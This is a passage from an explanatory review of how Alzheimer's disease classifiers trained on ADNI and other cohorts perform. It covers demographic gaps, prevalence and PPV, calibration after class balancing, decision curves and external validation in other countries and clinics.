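Only seven Black participants went from MCI to AD, so each one accounts for 14 percentage points of sensitivity, and a single patient could explain the entire gap in the logistic regression. That gap had a standard deviation of 51.6 points over the ten test sets. The results for Asian participants are even less stable. In the paper's summary, the SVM's sensitivity for MCI is 24.3 points lower for Asian than for White participants. In its detailed results, the SVM does better for Asian participants than for any other group on progression from CN to MCI, but only two Asian participants progressed.

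The result is firmer for Hispanic participants, whose sensitivity was at least 20 points lower in all six comparisons and who also had more false alarms. But the results for all three models come from the same 15 people, so the models' agreement is not three separate confirmations. Yuan and colleagues warn against firm conclusions for these groups, and they could not identify the cause, which might be the small samples, errors in the recorded stages or the algorithms.

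For a diagnostic claim, the uncertainty matters as much as the gaps, because a cohort with seven Black participants who progressed cannot show whether a model works for Black patients.

In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) trained logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest and XGBoost on 757 ADNI participants with MCI or AD, then applied methods to reduce differences between the sexes. Disparate impact, the ratio of the two sexes' rates of a given prediction, went from 1.167 to 0.823, which they describe as a reduced disparity. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.823 is slightly further from 1 than 1.167 is, so the correction seems to have replaced a gap in one direction with a similar gap in the other. Equal rates are the right goal only if men and women in the sample have AD equally often.

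*A Generalized Responsible AI Framework for Trustworthy Clinical Prediction*, also from 2026, used a prediction dataset drawn from ADNI. Its random forest reached 95% accuracy and its neural network 92%. For the neural network, it reports a difference between groups of 2.8 points in sensitivity but 12.4 points in equalised odds, so the groups probably differ more in their false alarm rates. The table of participants lists 4,962 White, 301 Black and 86 Asian entries. These must again be visits, not people, and the 86 Asian entries could come from fewer than 20 people.

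### Broader recruitment since 2020

In its 2016 protocol, ADNI expected 12% of participants to come from minority groups and described this as close to their 14% share of older Americans. In 2020, ADNI began a two-year pilot in which 13 sites worked with community organisations to recruit people. According to Rivera Mindt and colleagues, 94% of the new participants at those sites came from underrepresented groups.

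The fourth phase, ADNI4, extended this approach and aimed to recruit at least 50% of new participants from such groups, which include minority ethnic groups, people with 12 or fewer years of education and people in rural areas. It also relaxed the entry rules. A study partner now needs two hours of contact a week, and the spinal tap is optional. People with small strokes or white matter damage can join, and scores on the depression questionnaire must be below 10 instead of below 6. ADNI pays study partners as well as participants, and some sites test people in Spanish.

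*Alzheimer's clinical research data via R packages* breaks down the latest enrolment figures by phase.

| Phase | Average age | Women | Average years of education | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 75.2 | 42% | 15.5 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| ADNIGO | 71.6 | 46% | 15.8 | 90% | 3% | 6% |
| ADNI2 | 72.7 | 48% | 16.3 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| ADNI3 | 70.7 | 55% | 16.4 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
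| ADNI4 | 69.1 | 62% | 15.8 | 50% | 35% | 13% |
| All | 72.2 | 50% | 16.0 | 81% | 13% | 6% |

Half of ADNI4's 596 participants are White, compared with 93% in the first phase, so ADNI has probably met its diversity goal. Participants' education levels have hardly changed, and online recruitment does not seem to help. In *The ADNI4 Digital Study*, a trial of advertising aimed at Black and Latino older adults, 45% of participants came from minority groups, but only 4% had 12 or fewer years of education.

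ADNI's *Together Exploring Aging Minds* (2025) sets out its response, a sub-study of up to 200 people. Staff will recruit at health centres for poorer and rural communities, at community centres and at local events. Scans are optional, and ADNI hopes half the participants will have them. If the CDR interview proves impractical, a shorter questionnaire may replace it. These choices make it easier to take part, but they limit what the data can test. A classifier that needs an MRI scan could run on only about 100 of these people, and if the questionnaire replaces the CDR, Hashmi's model could not run on any of them.

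ADNI has changed the demographics of its participants more than the range of their clinical conditions. ADNI4 still excludes people with vascular dementia, Parkinson's disease or recent major depression, and the new sub-study also excludes people with significant neurological or psychiatric conditions. Even a classifier that scored equally well in every ethnic group in ADNI4 would not have been tested on many of the kinds of patients seen at the Freiburg clinic.

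The wider recruitment allows better checks of accuracy by race than Yuan and colleagues could make. ADNI has now enrolled 389 Black participants, five times as many as they had. If 16% had dementia at enrolment, as in ADNI overall, that would be about 60 people. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 60 people has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one for Hispanic participants, but not a gap of five points.

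## What 92% accuracy means when one patient in ten develops dementia

The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, as a study of US memory clinic patients shows.

James, Ranson and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Progression to Dementia*, used records from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which collects data from a different network of US research centres from ADNI's. They selected 15,307 people without dementia at their first visit and tried to predict who would be diagnosed with any kind of dementia within about two years. This is prediction rather than diagnosis, but it is scored the same way. XGBoost reached an accuracy of 92% and an AUC of 0.92.

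### Almost as many right answers from always saying "no"

Only 1,568 of the 15,307 people (10%) developed dementia. A program that predicted no dementia for everyone would be right about the 13,739 who did not, an accuracy of 89.8%. The table compares this accuracy with that of the four algorithms James and colleagues trained and two older risk scores, the Brief Dementia Screening Indicator (BDSI) and CAIDE.

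| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUC | Cases found, of 1,568 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92% | 45% | 97% | 66% | 0.92 | 698 |
| Random forest | 92% | 31% | 98% | 68% | 0.92 | 498 |
| SVM | 92% | 47% | 97% | 64% | 0.91 | 726 |
| Logistic regression | 92% | 47% | 97% | 62% | 0.92 | 732 |
| BDSI | 83% | 37% | 88% | 23% | 0.72 | 575 |
| CAIDE | 76% | 18% | 82% | 10% | 0.52 | 276 |
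| "No" for everyone | 90% | 0% | 100% | – | 0.50 | 0 |

XGBoost found 698 of the people who developed dementia and missed 870, more than half. Its PPV implies about 360 false alarms, so it classified about 340 more people correctly than the program that always predicts no dementia, a gain of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. The random forest had the same accuracy as logistic regression because it found 234 fewer cases but also raised fewer false alarms. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did as well as XGBoost, which James and colleagues call the most powerful of the four. The differences in AUC are no larger than the uncertainty in each figure.

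The AUC is much better evidence for the models than the accuracy, because it does not depend on how many patients developed dementia. A clinic could use the models' ranking of patients to decide whom to invite back first. BDSI and CAIDE ranked patients much less well, but their designers meant them to predict dementia over six and 20 years, respectively.

The models also needed no scans or spinal fluid. XGBoost and logistic regression still had an accuracy of 91% and an AUC of 0.89 with only six items from the first visit: the clinician's judgement of decline, a timed test of connecting numbers and letters, three parts of the CDR and the patient's level of independence. Most of these items resemble what clinicians consider when they later diagnose dementia, so some of the AUC probably reflects incorporation bias. Spectrum bias may also have raised the AUC, since at least half of the people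 who stayed free of dementia had a CDR-SB of 0 at the start.

Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may have been correct predictions. Clinicians reversed 130 of the 1,568 dementia diagnoses (8%) within two years. The random forest had predicted no dementia for 109 of these 130 people (84%), but also for 67% of the people whose diagnosis stood. James and colleagues suggest that machine learning could reduce such misdiagnoses by up to 84%, but that figure should be read alongside the 67%, because a program that predicted no dementia for everyone would have been right about all 130 reversals. XGBoost separated the two groups slightly better, predicting no dementia for 75% of the reversed cases and 54% of the others, a gap of 21 percentage points compared with the random forest's 17.

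The low sensitivity comes largely from the cut-off. James and colleagues counted a prediction as positive only if the model gave a probability of at least 50%, and few patients reach that in a group where the average risk is 10%.

### What a positive result is worth

What matters to a patient with a positive result is its positive predictive value, which follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

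PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all people tested who have the condition and test positive. The denominator adds the share who test positive without having it. If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 91%, its accuracy is 91% at any prevalence, but its PPV changes with prevalence. The table gives the results for 1,000 people tested.

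| Prevalence | Have the condition | Found | Missed | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 455 | 45 | 45 | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | 91 | 9 | 81 | 53% | 99% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 88 | 17% | 99.8% |

A positive result from this classifier multiplies the odds of having the condition by 0.91/0.09, or about ten. At a prevalence of 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1. At 2%, they rise from 1:49 to only about 1:5.

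A prevalence of 50% is realistic for dementia in a specialist clinic. *Cost of diagnosing dementia in a German memory clinic* reports dementia in 53 of 120 patients (44%), and *Detecting dementia in patients with normal neuropsychological screening* reports it in about 60% of patients at a clinic in Bern, Switzerland. But only 30 of the 120 German patients (25%) had Alzheimer's disease as their sole diagnosis. If the classifier had to identify those patients, its PPV would be 77% instead of 91%.

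The 10% row is closer to primary care, where *Blood-Based Biomarkers for Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care* (Hazan, Salemme and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 10 to 25% of patients have Alzheimer's pathology. It works through a test with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the minimum that a 2025 guideline sets for using a blood test to decide who needs further tests. At a prevalence of 20%, the test would find 180 cases per 1,000 people and raise 200 false alarms. *Prognostic value of Alzheimer's disease plasma biomarkers in the oldest-old* reports results from an actual primary-care cohort of very old people. A model based on age, sex, the APOE gene and the MMSE had a PPV of 20% for Alzheimer's-type dementia over four years, and replacing the MMSE with blood biomarkers raised it to 21%.

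The 2% is an assumed prevalence of undiagnosed dementia among older people screened whether or not they have symptoms. The prevalence would be higher if the screening were for amyloid instead. According to *Blood‐based pre‐screening in the SKYLINE secondary prevention Ph3 gantenerumab study*, 15.8% of one large group of volunteers without symptoms were amyloid-positive.

The type of practice is only a rough guide to prevalence, which depends on whom the doctors choose to test. *Blood-based biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease and incident dementia in the community* cites a study of 1,213 primary-care patients in which 33% had dementia and 44% had MCI. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across settings, which spectrum bias makes unlikely.

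When a condition is uncommon, specificity affects the PPV more than sensitivity does. XGBoost in the NACC study missed over half of the cases, yet its PPV was 66%, compared with 53% for the classifier with 91% sensitivity and 91% specificity at nearly the same prevalence.

### Probabilities after balancing the classes

A model's probability could give a doctor more information than a yes or no, if it is calibrated. But when one class is rare, many teams balance the classes before training so that the model doesn't neglect the rare one, and this interferes with calibration. They discard records from the larger class, duplicate records from the smaller one or, as Hashmi did, add artificial records interpolated from real ones (SMOTE).

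In the balanced data, half the people have the condition, so the model learned from odds of 1:1. If the real share is 10%, the real odds before any measurement are 1:9, and the model's predicted odds are about nine times too high. A predicted probability of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of 10%, and a predicted 90% (odds of 9:1) corresponds to 50%.

Experiments with logistic regression match this closely. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated patients and measured the average error in the predicted log odds, which should be zero. When 10% of patients had the condition, the typical error after balancing was −2.1 or lower, where a negative value means that the predictions are too high. Overestimating the odds ninefold would give an error of about −2.2.

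Balancing did not improve the AUC either. In real data on ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, a model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at a cut-off of 50%. Balancing brought both to roughly 70–78%, but so did lowering the original model's cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to XGBoost, random forests and SVMs. In every scenario, models trained without balancing were calibrated at least as well as models trained with it, though balancing slightly improved the AUC of SVMs and random forests when the condition was rare. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found much the same in ten clinical datasets with 605,842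 patients. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, duplicating cases left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. SMOTE raised the score only to 0.043.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) also found that SMOTE does little damage to tree-based models. Across five datasets, the models' average calibration error was 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 when people from the larger class were discarded. It is therefore uncertain how much Hashmi's artificial patients distorted the probabilities, and nobody can work it out from the accuracy or the AUC.

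Recalibration can repair the probabilities. A team compares predicted probabilities with outcomes in people who were not used for training and who have the condition as often as real patients do, then fits a correction. The simplest correction shifts all the log odds by the same amount. Platt scaling also stretches or compresses them, and isotonic regression fits any curve that keeps patients in the same order. Liu reduced the error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always restore calibration, but they only shifted the log odds, which cannot fix predictions that are too extreme at both ends. This difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement.

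*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, by Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, proposes a formula that directly corrects the probabilities after patients are randomly duplicated or discarded. Liu found that such a formula does not work after SMOTE, because the artificial patients also change the distribution of measurements within the rare class.

Recalibration may only make a model's predicted probabilities as accurate as they would have been without balancing. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, a logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.180 with SMOTE, 0.123 after recalibration and 0.122 without SMOTE. Few researchers who work on SMOTE check for this problem. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) searched 76 papers for the usual calibration measures and found none that used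 them to evaluate a method.

ADNI's mix of participants can cause the same error without any balancing. Among its CN and AD participants, 28% had dementia at enrolment. If a classifier trained on them were perfectly calibrated and then used in a practice where 10% of patients have dementia, a predicted probability of 70% would correspond to a true probability of about 40%, even if the patients were otherwise just like ADNI's. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* also found that XGBoost's probabilities for ADNI participants were somewhat overconfident.

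### Choosing a cut-off by the harm of each error

Even with calibrated probabilities, someone has to decide how high the risk must be before a doctor acts. That threshold depends on what happens to people who get a wrong result.

A false alarm can lead to scans, a lumbar puncture, and months of fear about a disease the person does not have. An uncorrected error could lead to treatment with an antibody against amyloid, which can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Doctors confirm amyloid before they prescribe these drugs, so most false alarms should end before that point. A wrong diagnosis of Alzheimer's can also end the search for a treatable cause. In the German clinic, 33 of the 120 patients had depression or another psychiatric condition instead of dementia or MCI. *Assessment of memory complainers in São Paulo, Brazil*, a small study of one clinic, reported more diagnoses of depression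 than of Alzheimer's disease (26.9% against 17.3%).

False alarms also take up appointments that other patients need. *A national survey of dementia diagnosis and care in English memory services* (Kelsey, Demnitz-King and colleagues, 2026) found that most services receive about 100 referrals a year for each full-time member of staff. In the 2% example, screening 1,000 people would produce 106 positive results, about a year of referrals for one full-time staff member, and 18 of those people would have the condition.

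A person the model misses may lose time for treatment and for planning while they can still take part in decisions. They may also lose the chance to have the cause investigated early.

Decision-curve analysis puts both kinds of error on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, start from the lowest risk at which a doctor and patient would want to act, called the threshold probability. Someone who would act at 10%, but not below it, accepts nine unnecessary interventions to reach one person who needs it. This means that they consider a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were four times as bad, the threshold would be 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The net benefit of a model is then

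net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

where N is the number of people tested. Researchers calculate this for a range of reasonable thresholds and compare the model with acting on everyone and acting on no one. A model that does not beat both has no use at that threshold.

A classifier could help decide whether to invite a NACC patient back for early follow-up. James and colleagues report XGBoost's results at a cut-off of 50%. If its scores follow bell curves and its probabilities are calibrated, an AUC of 0.92 implies that sensitivity and specificity would both be about 84% at a cut-off of 10%. The table shows counts and net benefit per 1,000 patients.

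| Who is invited back | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit if both errors are equally bad | Net benefit if a miss is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 102 | 898 | −796 | 2 |
| XGBoost, cut-off 50% | 46 | 24 | 22 | 43 |
| XGBoost, cut-off 10% (estimate) | 86 | 144 | −58 | 70 |

If both errors are equally bad, XGBoost at a cut-off of 50% has a net benefit of 22 per 1,000. This equals its 2.2-point gain in accuracy over always answering "no", because accuracy weights a missed case and a false alarm equally. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the 10% cut-off is clearly better, although its accuracy is 84%, below that of always answering "no". The two cut-offs have the same net benefit when a miss is three times as bad.

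This estimate of the lower cut-off's benefit is rough. At XGBoost's actual specificity of 97%, the bell curves predict a sensitivity of 54%, but the real figure was 45%. James and colleagues could calculate the benefit exactly from their predictions.

*A multidimensional ODE-based model of Alzheimer's disease progression* includes a decision curve for predicting who will develop Alzheimer's disease, and its model was useful at thresholds up to 50%. Vickers and colleagues warn against using such a curve to choose the threshold, because the threshold should be based on the harms and set before anyone looks at the results.

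Different decisions about the same patient may need different thresholds. An extra appointment does little harm, so inviting someone back at a 10% risk of dementia can be reasonable. Few doctors would start an anti-amyloid antibody at a 10% chance that the patient has amyloid, and XGBoost's prediction of dementia from any cause is not an estimate of that chance.

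## ADNI-trained models tested on other research cohorts

A new clinic differs from ADNI in its scanners, the kinds of patients it sees and the doctors who make the diagnosis, as well as in the share of patients who have the condition. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these differences by training a classifier on ADNI and applying it, unchanged, to a cohort that another group recruited.

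Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, trained an SVM and a neural network on MRI scans from 336 people with AD and 520 controls in ADNI, then tested both on a Dutch biobank of memory-clinic patients from eight university medical centres. The Dutch test set contained 199 people with AD and 138 controls, who were patients worried about their memory but without measurable impairment. Without any further training, the researchers also checked whether the classifiers gave higher scores to people with MCI who later developed dementia than to those who did not.

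| Comparison | Algorithm | AUC in ADNI | AUC in the Dutch cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD against controls | SVM | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| AD against controls | Neural network | 0.933 | 0.876 |
| MCI that progressed against MCI that did not | SVM | 0.756 | 0.665 |
| MCI that progressed against MCI that did not | Neural network | 0.742 | 0.702 |

Bron and colleagues judged the external performance "quite high" and the drop minor, which is fair for AD against controls. The SVM ranked about 10% of patient-control pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6% in ADNI, although the Dutch scans came from a wider mix of machines and settings. The Dutch controls had also come to a clinic with a complaint, so they were a more realistic comparison group than volunteers. The drop was clearer in accuracy than in the AUC, because the confidence intervals for the two cohorts overlapped for the AUC but not for accuracy.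 Accuracy, unlike the AUC, depends on the cut-off, so the cut-off probably carried over less well than the ranking.

"Minor" is a less accurate description of the MCI result. The Dutch sample had only 139 people with MCI, 48 of whom progressed, so the SVM's AUC could plausibly be from 0.58 to 0.76. The task also differed between the cohorts. ADNI's MCI group had memory problems and a fixed three-year follow-up, while the Dutch group had a broader range of impairments and one to five years of follow-up.

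The researchers think that performance held up because the cohorts all used several centres, standardised cognitive tests and the same published diagnostic criteria. They attribute the drops in performance partly to the scanners and partly to entry rules, since the Dutch biobank did not apply ADNI's hard cut-offs on cognitive scores and the CDR.

The AD and control groups had nearly the same average age in ADNI (74.9 and 74.2) but not in the Dutch cohort (73.1 and 63.2). If ages are normally distributed, a classifier that used only age would reach an AUC of 0.76 in the Dutch cohort and 0.53 in ADNI. The brain shrinks with age, and Bron and colleagues corrected the scans for head size but do not report correcting them for age. Some of the 0.896 may therefore come from telling older brains from younger ones, and the drop in performance among people of similar age could be larger than the table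 suggests. Running the published models on Dutch patients and controls of matching ages would show whether it is.

### Tests in Korea and China

Models trained on hospital data instead of ADNI lose accuracy in a similar way on other datasets. Park, Shim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of an automatic classification algorithm*, trained XGBoost and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on MRI measurements of 102 brain regions from patients at one hospital in Seoul. The two algorithms distinguished AD from CN almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.953 for XGBoost and 0.951 for TabNet on the hospital's data and 0.871 for both on public datasets. With this drop, the share of patient-control pairs in which the model ranked the control as more likely to have AD rose from about 5% to 13%.

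The most recent test of an ADNI-trained model took place in Beijing. In *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that they had first trained on MRI scans from more than 200 sites and then adapted to Alzheimer's disease with 6,856 ADNI scans. In earlier tests, it had an AUC above 0.96 on ADNI and three other datasets, all from North America and Australia. Without retraining, it distinguished AD from normal cognition with an AUC of 0.913 in SILCODE, a Chinese cohort with 1,105 usable scans from 722 people.

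Lu and colleagues suspect that age caused most of the drop, because SILCODE participants were on average about nine years younger than the people in the training data. When they restricted the test to people of the same ages as in the training data, the AUC rose to 0.962. But that subset was small, and its confidence interval (0.917 to 0.992) overlaps the full sample's. SILCODE was an easier test than ADNI in one respect, because its clinicians diagnosed AD only in people with a global CDR of at least 1, whereas ADNI also accepts 0.5. The average MMSE score in SILCODE's AD group was 17.

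At a cut-off of 0.38, the model detected 119 of 125 scans from people with AD (sensitivity 95.2%) and misclassified 50 of 348 scans from people with normal cognition as AD (specificity 85.6%). Its PPV was 70.4% (119 of 169). Lu and colleagues did not retrain the model, but they chose the cut-off that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the SILCODE data. A hospital would need its own diagnosed patients to choose a cut-off this way. Lu and colleagues also warn against reading the score as a precise probability of AD without recalibration.

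The PPV leaves out people with MCI and those who worried about their memory. In another part of the study, 177 of 474 participants without dementia (37%) scored above the cut-off at their first visit. If the study's rates applied to all 83 people with AD and 639 without it at SILCODE enrolment, the model would flag about 79 people with AD and 239 without, and the PPV for a present diagnosis of AD would be roughly 25%. Not all of the 239 would be mistakes about the disease, because 52 of the 177 people with high scores were diagnosed with AD during follow-up, compared with 8 of the 297 with low scores. The score therefore looks useful for deciding whom to watch more closely, but as a diagnosis it would be wrong for most of the people it flagged.

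### An external test that a circular model can pass

In *An explainable machine learning approach for Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Alatrany, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained an SVM on NACC, the US research-centre data that James and colleagues used, and tested it on ADNI. It separated AD from CN in ADNI with 99% accuracy, higher than its accuracy on held-out NACC participants.

The model's inputs explain why. A selection algorithm reduced the NACC variables to 24 for this task. Seven came from an extended version of the CDR, including the ratings for memory, orientation, judgement and community affairs, and nine came from the questionnaire on everyday activities. Alatrany and colleagues also trained an SVM on just those four CDR ratings, and it reached 97.2% on NACC, compared with 97.3% for all 24 variables. Like ADNI's clinicians, NACC's diagnose people after the visit at which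 they rate the CDR, though without ADNI's fixed limits. The incorporation bias in Hashmi's model is therefore present in both cohorts here.

The SVM's results on the other tasks fit this explanation closely.

| Task | Accuracy on NACC | Accuracy on ADNI | Global CDR that ADNI required at entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN against MCI | 88.1% | 99.6% | 0 against 0.5 |
| CN against AD | 97.3% | 99.0% | 0 against 0.5 or 1 |
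| MCI against AD | 86.6% | 88.9% | 0.5 against 0.5 or 1 |
| All three | 84.7% | 90.5% | 0, then 0.5, then 0.5 or 1 |

Separating CN from MCI is usually harder than separating CN from AD, and it was harder on NACC. On ADNI it was the easiest task, with almost no errors. ADNI's entry rules make the two groups differ in the global CDR, and the ratings for the separate areas determine the global CDR. NACC has no such rule, so some people there have the same ratings but different diagnoses. In ADNI, people with MCI and people with AD can both have a global CDR of 0.5, and the SVM gained only about two points on separating them. The SVM improved most on the task where ADNI's rules separate the groups most sharply, which would be unlikely if it had learned something general about the disease.

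External validation tests a model on different patients, scanners and doctors, but often with the same definition of the diagnosis. A model whose inputs are part of that definition will do best where doctors follow it most strictly, and ADNI is stricter than most places. A high score on a second cohort is therefore evidence that the model can diagnose the disease only if its inputs were not part of the reference diagnosis there either. Alatrany and colleagues could have tested for this circularity by removing the CDR ratings and the activities questionnaire, or by scoring the model against amyloid scans in the ADNI participants who have them.

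Some of the paper's external results look unreliable. For CN against AD, it reports 98.3% accuracy, 80% sensitivity and no false alarms for the random forest on ADNI. These figures are consistent only if fewer than one in ten test participants had AD, but the SVM's accuracy and F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV) imply that nearly half did. The random forest's figures are also identical to the SVM's on a different task, so they may be a copying error.

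### The same frozen models on two cohorts

*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* describes seven models, including XGBoost and a random forest, that were trained on ADNI and then applied unchanged to two other cohorts. One was AIBL, an Australian study of ageing with recruitment and clinical protocols similar to ADNI's. The other was OASIS-3, a newer collection from the series that includes OASIS-1. The models' inputs for this task were the thickness of the brain's outer layer in many regions, age, sex, education, the APOE4 gene and, where available, proteins in spinal fluid. The inputs did not include cognitive scores.

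| Test data | Samples, CN and AD | Share CN | AUC across the models, AD against CN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, people held back | 833 | 63% | 0.913–0.935 |
| AIBL | 1,102 | 86% | 0.901–0.918 |
| OASIS-3 | 2,626 | 85% | 0.689–0.719 |

The models worked almost as well on AIBL, a cohort from another continent, as on ADNI, but on OASIS-3 they put nearly a third of the pairs of participants in the wrong order. Bron and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in earlier studies, where models lost little accuracy on cohorts with similar entry criteria and much more on cohorts with different ones.

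The paper attributes the poor result to OASIS-3's focus on people in the earliest phase of the disease, which gave it many cognitively normal participants and few with AD. The proportions alone cannot be the reason, because they are almost the same in AIBL and the AUC doesn't depend on them. The focus on early disease could still explain the result if, compared with ADNI, more of the normal participants already had some brain shrinkage or the people with AD had less. OASIS-3 also accepted people from the age of 45 and used different scanners from ADNI's. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

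Even where the AUC remained high, XGBoost missed many AD cases at the usual 50% cut-off. It detected only 61% of them in AIBL and 77% in OASIS-3. A doctor could not have predicted either figure from the ADNI results alone. The random forest's accuracy on OASIS-3 had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

Most of the models were reasonably well calibrated on ADNI and AIBL, but calibration worsened for all of them on OASIS-3, where their predictions were also least accurate. XGBoost was overconfident there, while a neural network designed to work with missing data had the smallest calibration error. A doctor would have no warning from the scores that the predictions on this cohort were less accurate.

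Hüppi, Langer and Hebling Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, help to rule out the explanation that OASIS-3 is simply a hard dataset. They trained random forests to predict how fast a person's CDR-SB and MMSE scores would get worse each year, using 1,237 people from ADNI and 662 from OASIS-3. Models trained and tested within ADNI explained 41% of the variation in CDR-SB decline and 33% in MMSE decline, and those trained and tested within OASIS-3 explained 42% and 33%. Models trained on one cohort and tested on the other explained only 18 to 35%. Differences in how fast people declined did not account for this drop.

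### Three kinds of shift between datasets

Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains*, name three ways two datasets can differ. In covariate shift, the distribution of the measurements changes, for example because a different scanner makes the cortex look thicker. In label shift, a diagnosis becomes more or less common. In concept shift, the relationship between measurements and diagnosis changes, and the same measurements go with a different diagnosis because doctors apply different criteria or patients have other illnesses as well.

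Each kind of shift needs a different remedy. If only the share of people with AD changes, a team can correct the probabilities with the new prevalence, without changing the model. If a scanner changes the measurements, the team can often adjust for it with scans from the new site, even without diagnoses (domain adaptation). Concept shift is harder to fix. When Dutch doctors apply broader criteria for MCI than ADNI does, adjusting the scans can't correct for the difference, and the team needs newly diagnosed patients from the clinic. A hospital that receives a finished product usually has no such data prepared, and it can't tell from the model's output which kind of shift it is facing.

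Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies that tried to make models work across datasets. They list six things that can change between a model's development and its use: the equipment, the population, the site, the clinical task, the passage of time and the workflow. Workflow includes problems such as missing tests and staff who perform tests differently. Most of the studies dealt with differences in equipment and fewer with a change of site, while the other four received much less attention. One person did the searching and selection, so the review may have missed some studies. Because it included only studies that set out to deal with differences between datasets, other studies have probably dealt with these differences even less.

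Researchers can study scanners with the public datasets they already have, which probably explains the imbalance. Studying workflow requires a clinic.

### How often researchers test on other data

For much of this field's history, few researchers tested their models on independent data. Lu and colleagues cite three systematic reviews of Alzheimer's classifiers from 2017 to 2020. In the first, 2 of 81 studies used an independent dataset for validation, compared with none of 16 in the second and 6 of 114 in the third.

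Pellegrini, Ballerini and colleagues (2018) reviewed 111 studies published between 2006 and 2016 in *Machine learning of neuroimaging for assisted diagnosis of cognitive impairment and dementia*. Of the 144 comparisons between diagnostic groups in the Alzheimer's disease studies, 119 (83%) used ADNI alone and only five combined it with another dataset. The reviewers wrote that relying on one dataset makes methods easier to compare, but probably inflates accuracy and makes the results less applicable to clinics. They added that several papers might have inflated their accuracy by including current cognitive scores among the inputs.

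Most accuracies for distinguishing healthy people from people with AD were between 80% and 100%. Pellegrini and colleagues called this "the least important distinction" from a clinical perspective, useful mainly as a first check that a method can work. Accuracies for predicting which people with MCI would develop AD ranged from 50% to 85%. These figures describe work up to 2016. The 2026 studies discussed here show that some teams now test frozen models on several cohorts and also report calibration, but Hüppi and colleagues write that researchers often do not evaluate whether such models generalise.

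An external test on a research cohort can expose a model that depends on ADNI's peculiarities. For example, the scan numbers and repeat visits in Li and colleagues' data would not help a classifier in AIBL. Bron and colleagues' SVM passed such a test with an AUC of 0.896 on Dutch patients, which is good evidence that it had learned a pattern of brain shrinkage associated with an AD diagnosis in more than one country.

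The same test gives much less information about patients whom both cohorts left out. The Dutch biobank enrolled 1,026 memory-clinic patients with a range of cognitive problems. Bron and colleagues selected the 557 who had a recent high-resolution scan and a diagnosis of AD, MCI or memory complaints without impairment. Selecting by diagnosis excluded anyone with frontotemporal, vascular or Lewy body dementia, so the SVM never had to tell these diseases from Alzheimer's, as it might have to when a doctor orders a scan for a new patient who has not yet been diagnosed.

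## Research-trained models tested on hospital patients in Freiburg, Paris and London

Klöppel and colleagues included patients with dementias other than Alzheimer's in their study at the Freiburg memory clinic. They trained a linear SVM on more than 1,600 MRI scans, with the largest share from ADNI and the rest from AIBL and four memory clinics.

Software estimated how much grey matter was at each point in the brain, and the SVM compared the resulting maps. For each person, the SVM gave probabilities of healthy ageing, Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and Lewy body dementia, which added up to 100%. The table lists the AUC for telling each group from all the others.

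| Group | AUC in the training data | AUC in Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Lewy body dementia | 0.92 | Only 4 patients |

The SVM separated healthy people from patients as well in Freiburg as in the training data, although the Freiburg scans came from a new machine. But the healthy people were 18 recruited volunteers, and Klöppel and colleagues describe telling them apart from patients as clinically less difficult. The SVM was much less accurate among the patients. Its AUC of 0.76 for Alzheimer's disease means that in about a quarter of pairs of one patient with Alzheimer's and one with another dementia, the patient with the other dementia had the higher Alzheimer's score.

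### The people on the other side of the comparison

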